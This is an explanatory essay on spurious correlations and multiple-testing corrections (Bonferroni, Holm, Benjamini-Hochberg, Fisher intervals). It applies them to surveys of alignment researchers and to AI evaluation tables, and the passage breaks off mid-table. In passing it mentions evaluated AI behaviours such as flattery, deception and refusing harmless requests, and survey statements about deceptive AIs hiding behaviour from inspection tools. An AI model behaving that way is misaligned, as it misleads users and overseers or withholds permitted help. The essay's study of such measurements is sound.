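# Spurious correlations between questions in small pooled surveys, and what they imply for reading AI evaluation data

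## Correlations in a table of answers, and what makes one spurious

A correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. It is spurious if it misleads readers about why the quantities move together or whether they would do so again in new data. This is an old problem in survey research. A long questionnaire contains many pairs of questions, and some pairs will look related even when no belief or trait connects them. Researchers who test AI systems now face the same problem when they score a few dozen language models on dozens of behaviours, such as flattery, deception or refusing harmless requests, and look for behaviours that go together.

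Surveys and AI evaluations produce the same kind of table. A survey table has one row per respondent and one column per question. An evaluation table has one row per AI model and one column per test or behaviour, with a score in each cell. The table in *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), an evaluation of how well models behave, covers 24 models and 37 behaviours. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave 25 models a questionnaire with 300 items about their own habits. Each model answered every item 30 times, and each cell holds the average of those 30 answers.

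An item is a column in either kind of table, and the formula for the correlation between two items is the same whether the rows are people or models. A survey respondent usually answers once, while Contreras could ask a model the same question repeatedly. But 30 answers from one model still make one row, and Contreras weighted the data accordingly, for an effective sample of 25.

### The 2026 alignment polls

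A survey from the summer of 2026 shows how such a table is made and how untidy it can be. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that tries to build compassion for all sentient beings into AI systems, wanted to know where people in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, stand on disputed questions. It first sent 14 statements to a panel of 14 researchers, who answered privately on an 11-point scale from disagree to agree. On 30 July, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) opened the polls to anyone on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement.

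CaML's *community polls on alignment controversies ii* lists the 15 statements that the public saw. They range from "Current AIs are capable of suffering" to "Benchmarks will become useless due to eval awareness", where eval awareness is a model's ability to notice that it is being tested. The panel did not see the last statement on the list, which is about whether compassion should be among the characteristics that alignment promotes.

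The community cast 1,444 votes, an average of about 96 per statement. People could skip statements, so the number varied. For example, 73 people voted on whether research into s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale) is on track. For each group and statement, CaML reported the lean, which is the average answer on a scale from -5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree), and the standard deviation (SD), which measures how far answers spread around that average.

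The groups differed most on whether s-risk work matters more at the margin than work on x-risks (risks of extinction or a comparable catastrophe). The community leaned against (-1.2) and the panel in favour (+1.2), though the panel was split (SD 3.2). Both groups doubted that s-risk research is on track; only 3 of the 73 community voters thought so. In the community, 84% agreed that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from tools that inspect a model's inner workings, while the panel averaged near the middle (+0.4, SD 2.6). The compassion statement had the most agreement, at 89%. The community was most divided over whether AI safety researchers neglect non-human suffering (SD 3.1).

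CaML kept the two groups separate and published no correlations between statements. The published averages can't show whether people who favour s-risk work also tend to think that current AIs can suffer. A correlation between the panel's 14 averages and the community's would show how alike the two groups are, but not whether the same individuals hold both views. That would require each person's answers, and there would be 91 pairs of statements to look through.

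There are reasons to hesitate before putting all the rows into one table, even though the panel has only 14 members. The panel is unusual. Howie Lempel, commenting under the report, counted about five of the 14 as primarily animal welfare or digital sentience researchers, and CaML accepted the point. The groups may also overlap, since the panellist Michael Dickens commented on several statements on the public page. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026) ran an earlier round of seven polls on the same forum in June, and Dickens and three other future panellists joined that discussion.

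Respondents also did not all answer quite the same question. On its public page, CaML told voters to treat "% agree" as their credence, meaning how probable they thought the statement was, which may not be the same as a point on a scale of agreement. CaML also gave the public clarifications that it wrote after hearing from the panel. Brazilek and colleagues added a definition of "deceptive AIs" after voting had opened, because a commenter complained that the phrase was imprecise. These differences are acceptable in a survey meant to start a discussion, but they mean that a single column in a pooled sample would hold answers to slightly different questions.

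### Measuring how two items move together

The usual measure is Pearson's correlation, r. For each row, take the distance of the first score from its column average and the distance of the second score from its own. Multiply the two distances, add up the products over all rows, and scale the total so that it falls between -1 and +1:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[ Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² ]

Suppose five invented respondents score -4, -2, 0, 2 and 4 on one statement and -1, 1, -2, -3 and 5 on another. Both columns average zero, so the paired scores can be multiplied directly, giving 4, -2, 0, -6 and 20, which add up to 16. The squares in each column add up to 40, so the correlation is r = 16/40 = 0.40.

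Spearman's version, rho, applies the same formula to ranks instead of scores, with tied scores sharing an average rank. Here it gives only 0.10, because the fifth respondent's score of 5 has a large effect on r but as a rank is only the highest of five. Ranks suit agree-disagree scales fairly well, since nobody knows whether the step from 1 to 2 means as much as the step from 4 to 5. Neither measure works on an item where every row has the same score, because the formula then divides by zero. *Pressure Reveals Character* excluded 27 test scenarios for this reason.

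Dropping the fifth respondent from the example changes r from 0.40 to -0.68. This is an extreme case of sampling error, the difference between the correlation in a sample and the correlation in the population it is meant to represent. Every sample has some sampling error, which tends to be large when the sample is small.

The p-value is a standard tool for dealing with correlations that arise by chance. It is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the observed one if the true correlation were zero. The chance that a result is a fluke also depends on how plausible the correlation was to begin with, so a p-value of 0.03 does not mean a 3% chance of a fluke.

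A confidence interval is more informative, because it shows which true values fit the data. Ronald Fisher's method starts by converting r to a new scale:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

On this scale the sampling error is roughly normally distributed, with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of rows. Taking the values 1.96 standard errors above and below z and converting them back to correlations gives a 95% interval. If researchers drew many fresh samples, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true correlation.

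CaML has published no correlations from its polls to try this on, but an earlier survey of the same field has one. In 2024 the company AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) described the project as exploratory. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports, among its miscellaneous findings, that researchers who discounted future money more steeply also tended to see more promise in theoretical alignment work (r = 0.19, p = 0.03).

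Here z is 0.192, and with n = 125 its standard error is 1/√122, or 0.091. The interval on the z scale runs from 0.015 to 0.370, which converts back to correlations of 0.01 to 0.35. Dividing z by its standard error gives 2.12. Under a normal distribution, the probability of a value at least that far from zero in either direction is 0.034, which matches the published p-value.

AE Studio called this a moderate correlation, which seems too strong. A straight-line relation between the two items accounts for less than 4% of the variation in either one (the square of r). The true correlation could be anywhere from near zero to 0.35. AE Studio nonetheless suggested that people who discount the future may feel less urgency about alignment, and so have more patience for theory. This may be right, but it is easy to write a similar explanation for almost any pair of items, whether the correlation is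 positive or negative.

Correlations quickly become less reliable as the number of rows falls. The figures below come from Fisher's formula and the standard significance test, for sample sizes that match the studies above.

| Rows | Example | 95% interval around r = 0.30 | Weakest r with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | CaML's panel | -0.27 to 0.72 | 0.53 |
| 25 | Contreras's models | -0.11 to 0.62 | 0.40 |
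| 73 | CaML's community, on s-risk progress | 0.08 to 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 125 | AE Studio's researchers | 0.13 to 0.45 | 0.18 |

On the panel alone, two statements would need a correlation above 0.5 to pass the usual significance test, and few pairs of opinions are that strongly correlated. The threshold is not much lower for a table of 25 models, which is a fairly typical size for an evaluation table.

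These formulas also assume that the rows are independent draws from one population and that the scores are roughly normally distributed. With few rows, the choice of method can change whether an interval includes zero. Contreras used a bootstrap, which draws 25 models at random from the original 25, with repeats allowed, recomputes the correlation, and does this 10,000 times to see how much it varies. The correlation between how wordy models described themselves as being and how wordy human raters found them was 0.40, with a bootstrap interval from -0.18 to 0.70. Fisher's formula gives about 0.01 to 0.69, which just excludes zero. The intervals probably differ because a few models account for much of the correlation, which weakens or reverses in draws that leave them out. It would be unwise to base a conclusion on whether the interval includes zero.

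### Four meanings of "spurious"

Karl Pearson coined the term "spurious correlation" in 1897 for a specific problem with ratios. G. Udny Yule's textbook, *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics*, illustrates it with bones. If someone measures three bones of the human skeleton, groups the measurements in threes at random, and divides the first two in each group by the third, the two ratios will have a correlation of nearly 0.5, even though the bones in each group are unrelated. The ratios correlate because they share a denominator, so both go up when the third bone is short. If all three bones vary by the same proportion, the denominator supplies about half the variation in each ratio, and that half is common to both. Two features of the same AI response, each counted per hundred words, could correlate for the same reason.

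Pearson soon used the word more widely. Judea Pearl's lecture slide *Pearson's Shock* quotes him on mixtures of unlike groups, which can show a correlation even when none of the groups has one. "This correlation may properly be called spurious", Pearson wrote, before qualifying the remark. *Correlations Genuine and Spurious in Pearson and Yule* (Aldrich, 1995) traces the history of several cases, examined between them by Pearson and Yule, where the usual reading of a correlation fails. People now use "spurious" for at least four different faults, and it helps to distinguish them because p-values and confidence intervals guard against only one.

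A correlation is due to chance when the true correlation is zero, or close to it, and the rows at hand happen to line up. AE Studio's correlation of 0.19 may be an example. It comes from a project that, in the company's words, set out to "cast a wide psychometric net", and a search through enough unrelated pairs will turn up some with p-values of 0.03. The correlation may still be real. A new sample of researchers could test this, since a chance correlation tends to disappear in new data.

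Adding more rows won't remove a correlation caused by mixing groups if the mixture stays the same. Suppose someone did pool CaML's panel with the community. Panellists were more favourable to s-risk work than the community and less convinced that deceptive AIs can hide from inspection tools. Pooling the two groups would therefore push the correlation between the two statements downwards, even if the opinions were unrelated within each group. A reader might conclude that caring about s-risks makes people trust the tools, when the correlation reflects whom CaML invited. Combining models from several developers in one evaluation table can create spurious correlations in the same way.

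A correlation can also come from how the items are measured. If the same source of error affects two items, they will move together whether or not the things they are meant to measure are related. Four of CaML's 15 statements contain the word "suffering", and voters did not agree on what it meant. One voter took a statement about the end of animal suffering to cover all suffering, and another took it to mean only the egregious kind. Someone with a broad definition has reason to doubt that animal suffering will end, and perhaps also to grant that current AIs can suffer. The two answers would then correlate because of the definition, even if people's views on animals and on machines were unrelated. Pearson's ratios are another example, because they share a denominator.

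Contreras found what may be a case of this in AI models. One scale measured responsiveness, roughly how far a model adapts to and engages with the user. The models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with scores from LLM judges, which are language models that rate other models' answers, but at 0.18 with human ratings of the same behaviour. Perhaps the self-descriptions and the judges' scores both reflect the same idea of what a good assistant sounds like. Contreras treats the pattern as only suggestive, which is reasonable with 25 models and a p-value of 0.04 for the difference between the two correlations.

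The last fault is the hardest to call an error. Two items may correlate because they share a real common cause. The correlation will then survive new samples and better measurement, but it isn't informative about that particular pair. One voter in CaML's polls, Vakus Drake, asked for a question on whether respondents believe in objective moral truths, and for a way to filter the other results by it. If that belief shapes many of the answers, many pairs of statements will correlate, and no single pair will need its own explanation. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, about 95% of the correlations between behaviours were positive, with an average of 0.54. A general factor, a single dimension behind many items, would produce this pattern, so a correlation between two particular behaviours in that table is unsurprising.

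Whether this correlation counts as spurious depends on how it is used. A model's score on one behaviour can be used to guess its score on the other. But the correlation is not evidence that training a model out of the first behaviour will also remove the second, because the training might leave their common cause untouched.

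## How many correlations appear by chance when every pair is compared

In a table with k items, each item can be paired with k − 1 others. Multiplying k by k − 1 counts every pair twice, so there are k(k − 1)/2 distinct pairs. The 14 statements that CaML put to its panel make 91 pairs, and the 37 behaviours in *Pressure Reveals Character* make 666.

If none of the items are related, each pair still has a 5% probability of a p-value below 0.05, by definition. The expected number of false positives for k items is therefore 0.05 × k(k − 1)/2, which is about 4.6 for the 14 statements and 33 for the 37 behaviours. Recruiting more respondents lowers the correlation that a pair needs to reach significance, but it doesn't reduce the expected number of false positives.

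The actual number of false positives varies around the expected number, with a standard deviation of about 2 for 91 pairs and 6 for 666. The probability of at least one false positive in 91 independent tests is 1 − 0.95^91, or 99.1%.

Some items in real tables are related, so chance correlations occur in groups. If two statements are near-paraphrases and a third happens to correlate with one of them, it will probably correlate with the other too. The three then look like a cluster of beliefs, although only the paraphrases are related.

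A useful first check is to compare the whole table with what chance would produce. If the behaviours were unrelated, about half the correlations would be positive and their average would be near zero. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, nearly all of the 666 correlations were positive, so chance cannot explain the general pattern. Chance may still explain why one pair correlates more strongly than another.

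### The strongest correlation among unrelated items

People who search a table usually report the strongest correlations, so it helps to know how strong the strongest one would be if nothing were related. If the tests are roughly independent, the probability that none of 91 unrelated pairs has a p-value below some level p is (1 − p)^91. This probability is one half when p = 0.0076, so about half of all such tables will contain a pair with a p-value below that level.

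Fisher's formula converts this p-value into a correlation. Under a normal distribution, a two-sided p-value of 0.0076 corresponds to a distance of 2.67 standard errors from zero. With 14 respondents, the standard error on Fisher's scale is 1/√11, so the distance is 0.805, which converts back to a correlation of 0.67. With 87 respondents, the standard error is 1/√84 and the correlation is 0.28.

So if 14 people answered 14 unrelated questions, there would be about an even chance of finding a correlation above 0.67. Many readers would take a correlation that strong as good evidence of a connection. The table below uses the exact significance test instead of Fisher's approximation, so its figure for 14 respondents is slightly higher, at 0.68. The last column shows the value that the strongest chance correlation would exceed in only one survey out of 20.

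| Rows | Items | Pairs | Expected false positives | Typical strongest r | Exceeded in 1 table in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 91 | 4.6 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 87 | 14 | 91 | 4.6 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| 24 | 37 | 666 | 33 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

These figures ignore the sign of the correlation. They also treat the tests as independent, which is not quite true, since the correlations of A with B, A with C and B with C constrain one another. Jiang (2004), in *The asymptotic distributions of the largest entries of sample correlation matrices*, showed that this matters little in large tables. Very strong chance correlations are rare and nearly unconnected, so their number follows approximately the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. Jiang used this to derive a formula for the largest correlation L in a table with n rows and k unrelated columns, where n and k are both large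 and have a fixed ratio:

P(nL² − 4 ln n + ln ln n ≤ y) → exp(−K e^(−y/2)), with K = 1/[(n/k)² √(8π)]

The arrow means that the left side approaches the right side as the table grows. Setting the right side to one half and solving for y and then L gives the typical largest correlation. For 14 rows and 14 columns, K is 0.199 and y is −2.49, which gives L = 0.71. For 87 rows the formula gives 0.27. Both are close to the values in the table, although the formula was not meant for tables this small. For 1,000 rows and 1,000 unrelated columns it gives 0.15, so even a very large sample will contain some correlations that look like weak real ones.

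Jiang's proof requires that extreme values be very rare, a condition that answers on a bounded scale always meet. It also assumes that all columns have the same distribution apart from their averages and spreads, which is often untrue of real survey questions. Later work has weakened Jiang's conditions. *Necessary and sufficient conditions for the asymptotic distributions of coherence* (2014) covers tables where the number of columns grows much faster than the number of rows.

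A common shortcut is to report every correlation above some cut-off, such as 0.3. Hero and Rajaratnam (2011), in *Large Scale Correlation Screening*, described an abrupt increase in the number of "discoveries" as the cut-off falls. With 87 respondents and 91 unrelated pairs of questions, chance alone would produce, on average, 0.4 correlations stronger than 0.3, about 6 stronger than 0.2, and 32 stronger than 0.1.

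Adding items to a survey also makes weak correlations much harder to tell from chance, but strong ones only slightly harder. *Foundational principles for large scale inference* (2015) shows that the sample needed to reliably detect correlations of 0.3 grows much faster with the number of variables than the sample needed for 0.8. By the calculation used above, keeping the typical strongest chance correlation below 0.8 takes about 10 rows for a table with 91 pairs and about 13 rows for a table with 666 pairs. Keeping it below 0.3 takes about 79 and 117 rows.

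The problem is worse when researchers combine several items to predict another one. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, defined the maximum spurious correlation as the strongest correlation that any combination of a given number of variables, chosen from a larger set, has with pure noise. In one of their examples, which uses gene activity in 90 people, a standard method for choosing predictors picked 25 of 47,292 measurements to predict the activity of one gene, and the predictions correlated at 0.92 with the real values. If the measurements were unrelated to the gene and to one another, the best single one would typically correlate with it at about 0.44, and a combination of 25 could correlate far more strongly. Fan and colleagues therefore call a result a spurious discovery if its correlation falls below the 90th or 95th percentile of the distribution of the maximum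 spurious correlation.

The same would happen in a much smaller evaluation table. Suppose someone measures 37 unrelated behaviours in 24 models and tries to predict one from the other 36. Fan and colleagues' approximation gives a correlation of just under 0.5 for the best single predictor and more than 0.6 for the best two together. To support a claim that two cheap tests can replace an expensive one, the correlation needs to be clearly higher than that, or to hold up on models that were not used to choose the tests.

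### Tests that nobody ran

So far we have assumed one test per pair. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) argue that the relevant number of tests is usually larger, even when researchers run only one and report it honestly. A researcher may run one reasonable analysis but would have run a different reasonable one if the data had looked different. Gelman and Loken think this is more common than "fishing", where someone runs many tests and reports the best one.

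In their notation, y is the data and φ is all the choices in an analysis, such as whom to exclude and how to code the answers. A test with choices fixed in advance is T(y; φ). A researcher who makes the choices after seeing the data computes T(y; φ(y)), because φ now depends on y. The usual p-value assumes the choices would have been the same in every sample. If the researcher would have made different choices in other samples and found a significant result that way, the probability of a false positive is above 5%.

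Gelman and Loken give the example of a researcher who expects Democrats and Republicans to perform differently on a math test depending on whether its questions are about health care or the military. An effect found only in men would fit the theory, since men might be more ideological, and so would an effect found only in women, since women might be more sensitive to context. The researcher also has to decide where to divide the seven-point party identification scale and what to do with independents.

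Suppose a researcher would accept a correlation that is significant in the full sample, in the men alone or in the women alone, and that the two groups are equally large. If no questions are related, the probability that at least one of the three tests is significant is about 11.5% for each pair. Over 91 pairs, the expected number with at least one significant result rises from 4.6 with a single test to about 10 with all three. The published paper might still contain only one test per pair.

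Dropping items can have a similar effect. Gelman and Loken discuss a study by Petersen and colleagues whose main finding was that the association between men's upper-body strength (measured by arm circumference) and opposition to economic redistribution depended on socioeconomic status. In the US sample, this result was not significant on the original attitude scale, but it became significant after the researchers removed two items they considered unreliable. They had sensible reasons for removing the items, but they might not have examined them so closely if the first result had been significant.

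Gelman and Loken admit that criticising people for analyses they never ran may seem unfair, but defend it because a p-value is by definition a statement about data that nobody observed. The American Statistical Association later said that valid conclusions from p-values require knowing at least how many analyses researchers conducted. Gelman (2016) agreed in his response, *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, but added that even a complete list of those analyses is not enough, since one also needs to know what the researchers would have done with different data.

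Rubin (2017), in *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem*, also counts the alternative paths as additional tests. The four solutions are to use a stricter significance threshold, to register the analysis in advance, to report how the result changes under other reasonable choices, and to give up the Neyman–Pearson approach, which treats a test as a decision with a fixed error rate. Advance registration is probably the easiest to apply to a table of correlations, because researchers can name the few pairs they care about before collecting scores.

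Gelman and Loken think forking paths would do little harm in studies with large effects, large samples and precise measurements. An evaluation table with 24 rows lacks the large sample and may lack the other two. Its analysts also have many choices to make, such as whether to count two versions of a model as separate rows and whether to treat a refusal as a failure or as missing data.

### The 2025 survey of AI experts

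These problems arise in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of opinions about existential risk. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and received 111 responses. About two thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", on a five-point scale. They also rated their familiarity with eight technical concepts, four of them from AI safety. Another question asked when they thought people should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

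Field concluded that experts hold one of two worldviews. Some see AI as a controllable tool, and tend to think the risks are overstated and that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. Others see it as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. Field also found that people who knew less about AI safety were less worried, and suggested that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research.

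The nine statements, eight concepts and one question on timing make 18 items, or 153 pairs. Testing every pair in the full sample and in each of the three professional groups would take 612 tests. Respondents also rated the nine statements twice, before and after reading a short passage about AI, and either set of ratings could be used in a correlation. Familiarity was defined in two ways as well. When reporting how many experts were unfamiliar with a concept, Field counted those who had at most heard of it. But when comparing the beliefs of people who did and did not know a concept, Field counted only those who knew it well or fairly well as familiar, so those who knew "a little" were grouped with the unfamiliar. Both definitions are reasonable, and nothing suggests that Field chose between them to get a particular result.

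Field's appendix contains 24 correlation plots, each with r, a p-value and, where p is below 0.05, a label marking the result as significant. One pair appears twice, so there are 23 distinct pairs. They cover only two of the nine statements: that AGI is too far away to worry about, and that some AIs may deserve moral concern. Plotting all nine statements in the same way would give 72 distinct pairs. Field refers readers to GitHub for a full set of "15+" plots and mentions no correction for multiple tests.

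The plots label ten correlations as significant. If none of the 23 pairs were related, we would expect only 1.2 significant correlations by chance, so some of these beliefs are almost certainly related among the people who answered.

It is much harder to say which ones. The lowest p-value is 0.0025. If all 23 pairs were unrelated, the probability of at least one p-value that low would be about 5.6%, and with 72 pairs it would be about one in six. Bonferroni's correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.0022 for 23 pairs. Even the lowest p-value narrowly misses that threshold, so none of the ten would count as established on its own. This is a strict standard, and some might meet a less strict one.

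The main evidence for the two worldviews is a diagram connecting beliefs that correlate at 0.25 or more with a p-value below 0.05. The values of r and p in the appendix imply that only about 80 people answered both questions in a typical pair. With that many respondents, a correlation of 0.25 has a p-value of about 0.025, so the significance requirement excludes no further pairs. The nine statements and the timing question make 45 pairs, and about one of these should reach 0.25 by chance. Field also chose the statements with the strongest correlations for the diagram, which makes the beliefs look more tightly connected than they are across the whole survey.

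Still, I would expect most of the connections in the diagram to hold up in a new sample.

Someone who thinks catastrophic risks are overstated has an obvious reason to disagree that researchers should be concerned about them, so a correlation between the two answers was plausible before anyone collected data. Gelman and Loken make the general point that a claim needs less support from noisy data if it was likely beforehand.

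The evidence for the findings on familiarity is weaker. Knowing the term "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation) correlated at -0.23 with the belief that risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The p-value would be about 0.04 with 80 respondents and 0.015 with all 111. Four safety concepts and five key beliefs make 20 pairs, so one p-value below 0.05 would be unsurprising even if familiarity made no difference.

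The significance markers in this part of the survey also appear to be wrong. Field's chart of familiarity and beliefs gives two stars, meaning p < 0.01, to a correlation of 0.22, but a correlation of the same size in the appendix has a p-value of 0.047. A correlation of 0.22 would need more than 130 respondents to reach p < 0.01, and the survey had 111. Field's conclusion that unfamiliarity "strongly correlated" with lower concern is too strong, because the correlation is weak and may be due to chance.

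## Controlling the share of false discoveries

Bonferroni's correction discarded all ten significant correlations in Field's survey, although most of them are probably real. That seems too strict for someone who only wants to know which beliefs to study next. Other corrections allow a few false positives in order to find more of the real correlations.

### Two error rates

Suppose a researcher tests m pairs of items and declares R of them related, and V of those R are false positives. The familywise error rate is the probability that V is at least one. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false positives among the pairs declared related, or the average of V/R over many repetitions of the study. V/R counts as zero when R is zero.

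Benjamini and Hochberg proposed the FDR as an alternative to the familywise rate in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (1995). The two rates are equal when no pairs are related, because every discovery is then false and V/R is either 0 or 1. When some pairs are related, the FDR is lower. For example, one false positive among 50 discoveries is a familywise error, but V/R is only 2%.

Familywise control makes sense when a single false positive would do serious harm. For example, a developer might want to stop running an expensive safety test because a cheap one seems to predict its results, and would need to be sure that this particular correlation is real. Controlling the FDR is better suited to choosing which correlations to investigate further. *Identifying the Complete Correlation Structure in Large-Scale High-Dimensional Data Sets* (2023) argues that familywise control is unnecessarily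 strict for mapping all the correlations in a dataset.

An FDR of 5% means that the share of discoveries that are false averages 5% across datasets, including the many where the method finds nothing, which count as zero. The share in a particular list can be quite different. In a list of three discoveries, for example, it can only be zero, one third, two thirds or all.

### Four procedures

All four of the common procedures start with a p-value for each of the m pairs, sorted from smallest to largest. At the 5% level, they continue as follows:

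- Bonferroni: divide 0.05 by m, and keep every pair with a p-value at or below the result.
- Holm: compare the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), the next with 0.05/(m − 2), and so on. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold, and keep the pairs before it.
- Benjamini-Hochberg: compare the i-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × i/m. Find the largest i for which the p-value is at or below its threshold, and keep that pair and every pair with a smaller p-value.
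- Benjamini-Yekutieli: divide 0.05 by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, then follow the Benjamini-Hochberg steps with the result in place of 0.05.

The Bonferroni and Holm methods control the familywise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false positive. Bonferroni's method works because this probability cannot exceed the sum of the false-positive probabilities for the separate tests, which is at most m × 0.05/m = 0.05. Holm's thresholds rise because the correction no longer has to cover pairs that have already passed. Holm's method never keeps fewer pairs than Bonferroni's and needs no extra assumptions, so Bonferroni's only advantage is simplicity.

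The other two procedures control the FDR. The reasoning behind Benjamini-Hochberg is that if most of the m pairs are unrelated, about m × t of them will have p-values below some level t by chance. If i pairs in total fall below t, the false share is roughly m × t/i, so keeping it at or below 5% requires t to be at most 0.05 × i/m.

Suppose a survey has 91 pairs of statements. The five smallest p-values are 0.0001, 0.0008, 0.0015, 0.004 and 0.006, and the other 86 are above 0.05. The table shows the threshold for each p-value.

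| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg | Benjamini-Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00055 | 0.00055 | 0.00055 | 0.00011 |
| 0.0008 | 0.00055 | 0.00056 | 0.00110 | 0.00022 |
| 0.0015 | 0.00055 | 0.00056 | 0.00165 | 0.00032 |
| 0.004 | 0.00055 | 0.00057 | 0.00220 | 0.00043 |
| 0.006 | 0.00055 | 0.00057 | 0.00275 | 0.00054 |

Benjamini-Hochberg keeps three pairs, and the other methods keep one. Without correction the researcher would report five, about as many as chance would produce in 91 tests. But the smallest of 91 chance p-values would typically be around 0.01, so the evidence that at least one correlation is real comes from how small the p-values are.

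Benjamini-Hochberg can also keep a pair whose p-value is above its own threshold. If the second p-value had been 0.0012 instead of 0.0008, it would have been above its threshold of 0.0011, but the method would still have kept the pair because the third p-value is below its own threshold.

The stricter methods miss many real correlations. With 87 respondents, a pair of questions needs a correlation of about 0.36 to pass Bonferroni's threshold for 91 tests. If the true correlation is 0.30, the pair has about an 81% chance of reaching p < 0.05 but only about a 27% chance of passing Bonferroni.

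Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, say this loss is why many researchers do not correct at all. They cite a trial of the drug clodronate in women whose breast cancer had spread to the bones. The trial compared 18 outcomes, and its abstract presented six p-values below 0.05 as significant without correction. A familywise method would have kept two of them, and Benjamini-Hochberg would have kept four.

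Whether a pair passes Benjamini-Hochberg depends on the p-values in the rest of the table. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, the average correlation between pairs was 0.54 across 24 models, which has a p-value of about 0.0065. A pair with that correlation would fail Bonferroni by a wide margin, since the threshold for 666 pairs is 0.000075. It would pass Benjamini-Hochberg as long as at least 87 pairs had p-values that low, and probably several hundred do. The correction therefore removes very few pairs from a table where nearly all pairs correlate. This is reasonable, since few of the correlations are false positives, but it means that passing does not distinguish a pair from most of the others.

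### Pairs that share an item

Each of the 37 behaviours appears in 36 pairs, which are not independent pieces of evidence. If behaviour A is unrelated to B and C, but B and C are correlated with each other, then the chance errors in A's correlations with B and C are also correlated, by about as much as B and C are. Chance variation in one behaviour's scores can therefore produce spurious correlations across a whole row of a heat map, a colour-coded picture of a correlation table.

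Suppose 36 behaviours all correlate with one another at 0.54, and a 37th is unrelated to any of them. On average, 1.8 of the 37th behaviour's 36 correlations will have a p-value below 0.05, just as if the tests were independent. But a calculation based on the normal distribution shows that these false positives tend to occur together. In about half of such correlation tables, the 37th behaviour's row would have none, compared with 16% if the tests were independent. In about one table in 20, it would have nine or more, which would almost never happen with independent tests. An analyst might easily mistake nine related behaviours in one row for a syndrome.

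Efron (2007), in *Correlation and Large-Scale Simultaneous Significance Testing*, studied this effect in problems with hundreds or thousands of tests. Correlation between the tests can make the spread of chance results in a particular dataset much wider or narrower than theory predicts. The number of false positives then varies widely from one dataset to the next, even though its average stays the same.

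Corrections do not remove the swings. *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations* tested FDR procedures on about 610,000 datasets, drawn from simulated and real DNA data, in which every null hypothesis was true. The procedures controlled the FDR as guaranteed, and more than 95% of datasets produced no findings. But when the measurements were strongly correlated, the remaining datasets sometimes produced false findings for as many as 20% of all the features. So many discoveries that point the same way are not much more reassuring than a single one if the same noise could have produced them all.

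Dependence also affects whether the guarantee holds. Benjamini and Hochberg proved that their procedure controls the FDR when the tests are independent. Benjamini and Yekutieli extended the proof to a form of positive dependence, in which a high test statistic for an unrelated pair never makes high statistics elsewhere less likely. One-sided tests with positively correlated normal statistics meet this condition.

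A table of correlations often does not meet this condition, because its test statistics can be negatively correlated and most researchers use two-sided tests to catch negative correlations too. Benjamini and Yekutieli left open how far the guarantee extends to two-sided tests. Their variant of the procedure controls the FDR under any dependence, but it is much stricter, dividing the thresholds by 5.1 for 91 pairs and by 7.1 for 666.

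In *Large scale multiple testing of correlations*, Cai and Liu developed a method specifically for correlations. *The significance of neural inter-frequency power correlations*, a study of brain signals that adopted part of the method, describes it in two steps. The first converts each correlation into a statistic that is approximately normal if the true correlation is zero. The second sets a cut-off for these statistics that controls the FDR under a wide range of dependence. For each possible cut-off, it estimates how many unrelated pairs would exceed it by chance and divides this by the total number of pairs that exceed it. It then uses the lowest cut-off at which this ratio is 5% or less.

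This is close to the reasoning behind Benjamini-Hochberg. Cai and Liu prove that it works for correlation tables and add a bootstrap that estimates the rate of false positives from resampled data. The proof is asymptotic, meaning it applies in the limit as the data grow, so it gives limited assurance to someone with 24 models. *Asymptotic control of FWER under Gaussian assumption* (2020), which also covers correlation tests, has the same limitation for familywise control.

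With so few rows of data, a shuffling test is probably more useful. An analyst can check whether chance could explain one striking row of a heat map by shuffling that behaviour's scores among the models, leaving every other column alone, and recomputing the row. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how often chance produces as many significant correlations as the real data. The other columns keep their correlations with one another, so the test accounts for that dependence. It assumes that the models are interchangeable, which is doubtful if several come from the same developer.

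### What survived correction in ProactBench

In *ProactBench*, Harfi, Salimi and colleagues (2026) applied two of these corrections to AI scores. Their benchmark measures whether a model acts on needs that a user implies but doesn't state. It produces three scores. Emergent covers inferences from a single detail early in a conversation, and Critical covers conclusions that combine several details. Recovery measures whether the model adds something useful after the user has indicated that the task is finished. For example, when a user signs off before loading a car for an event, a good reply suggests packing in reverse order of installation.

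Harfi and colleagues used 16 models to compare these scores with six standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and following instructions. The nine scores make 36 pairs, and the table shows how many passed at the 5% level. The numbers for pairs of ProactBench scores come from subtracting the counts for the other groups from the published totals.

| Pairs | Number | Uncorrected | Benjamini-Hochberg | Holm |
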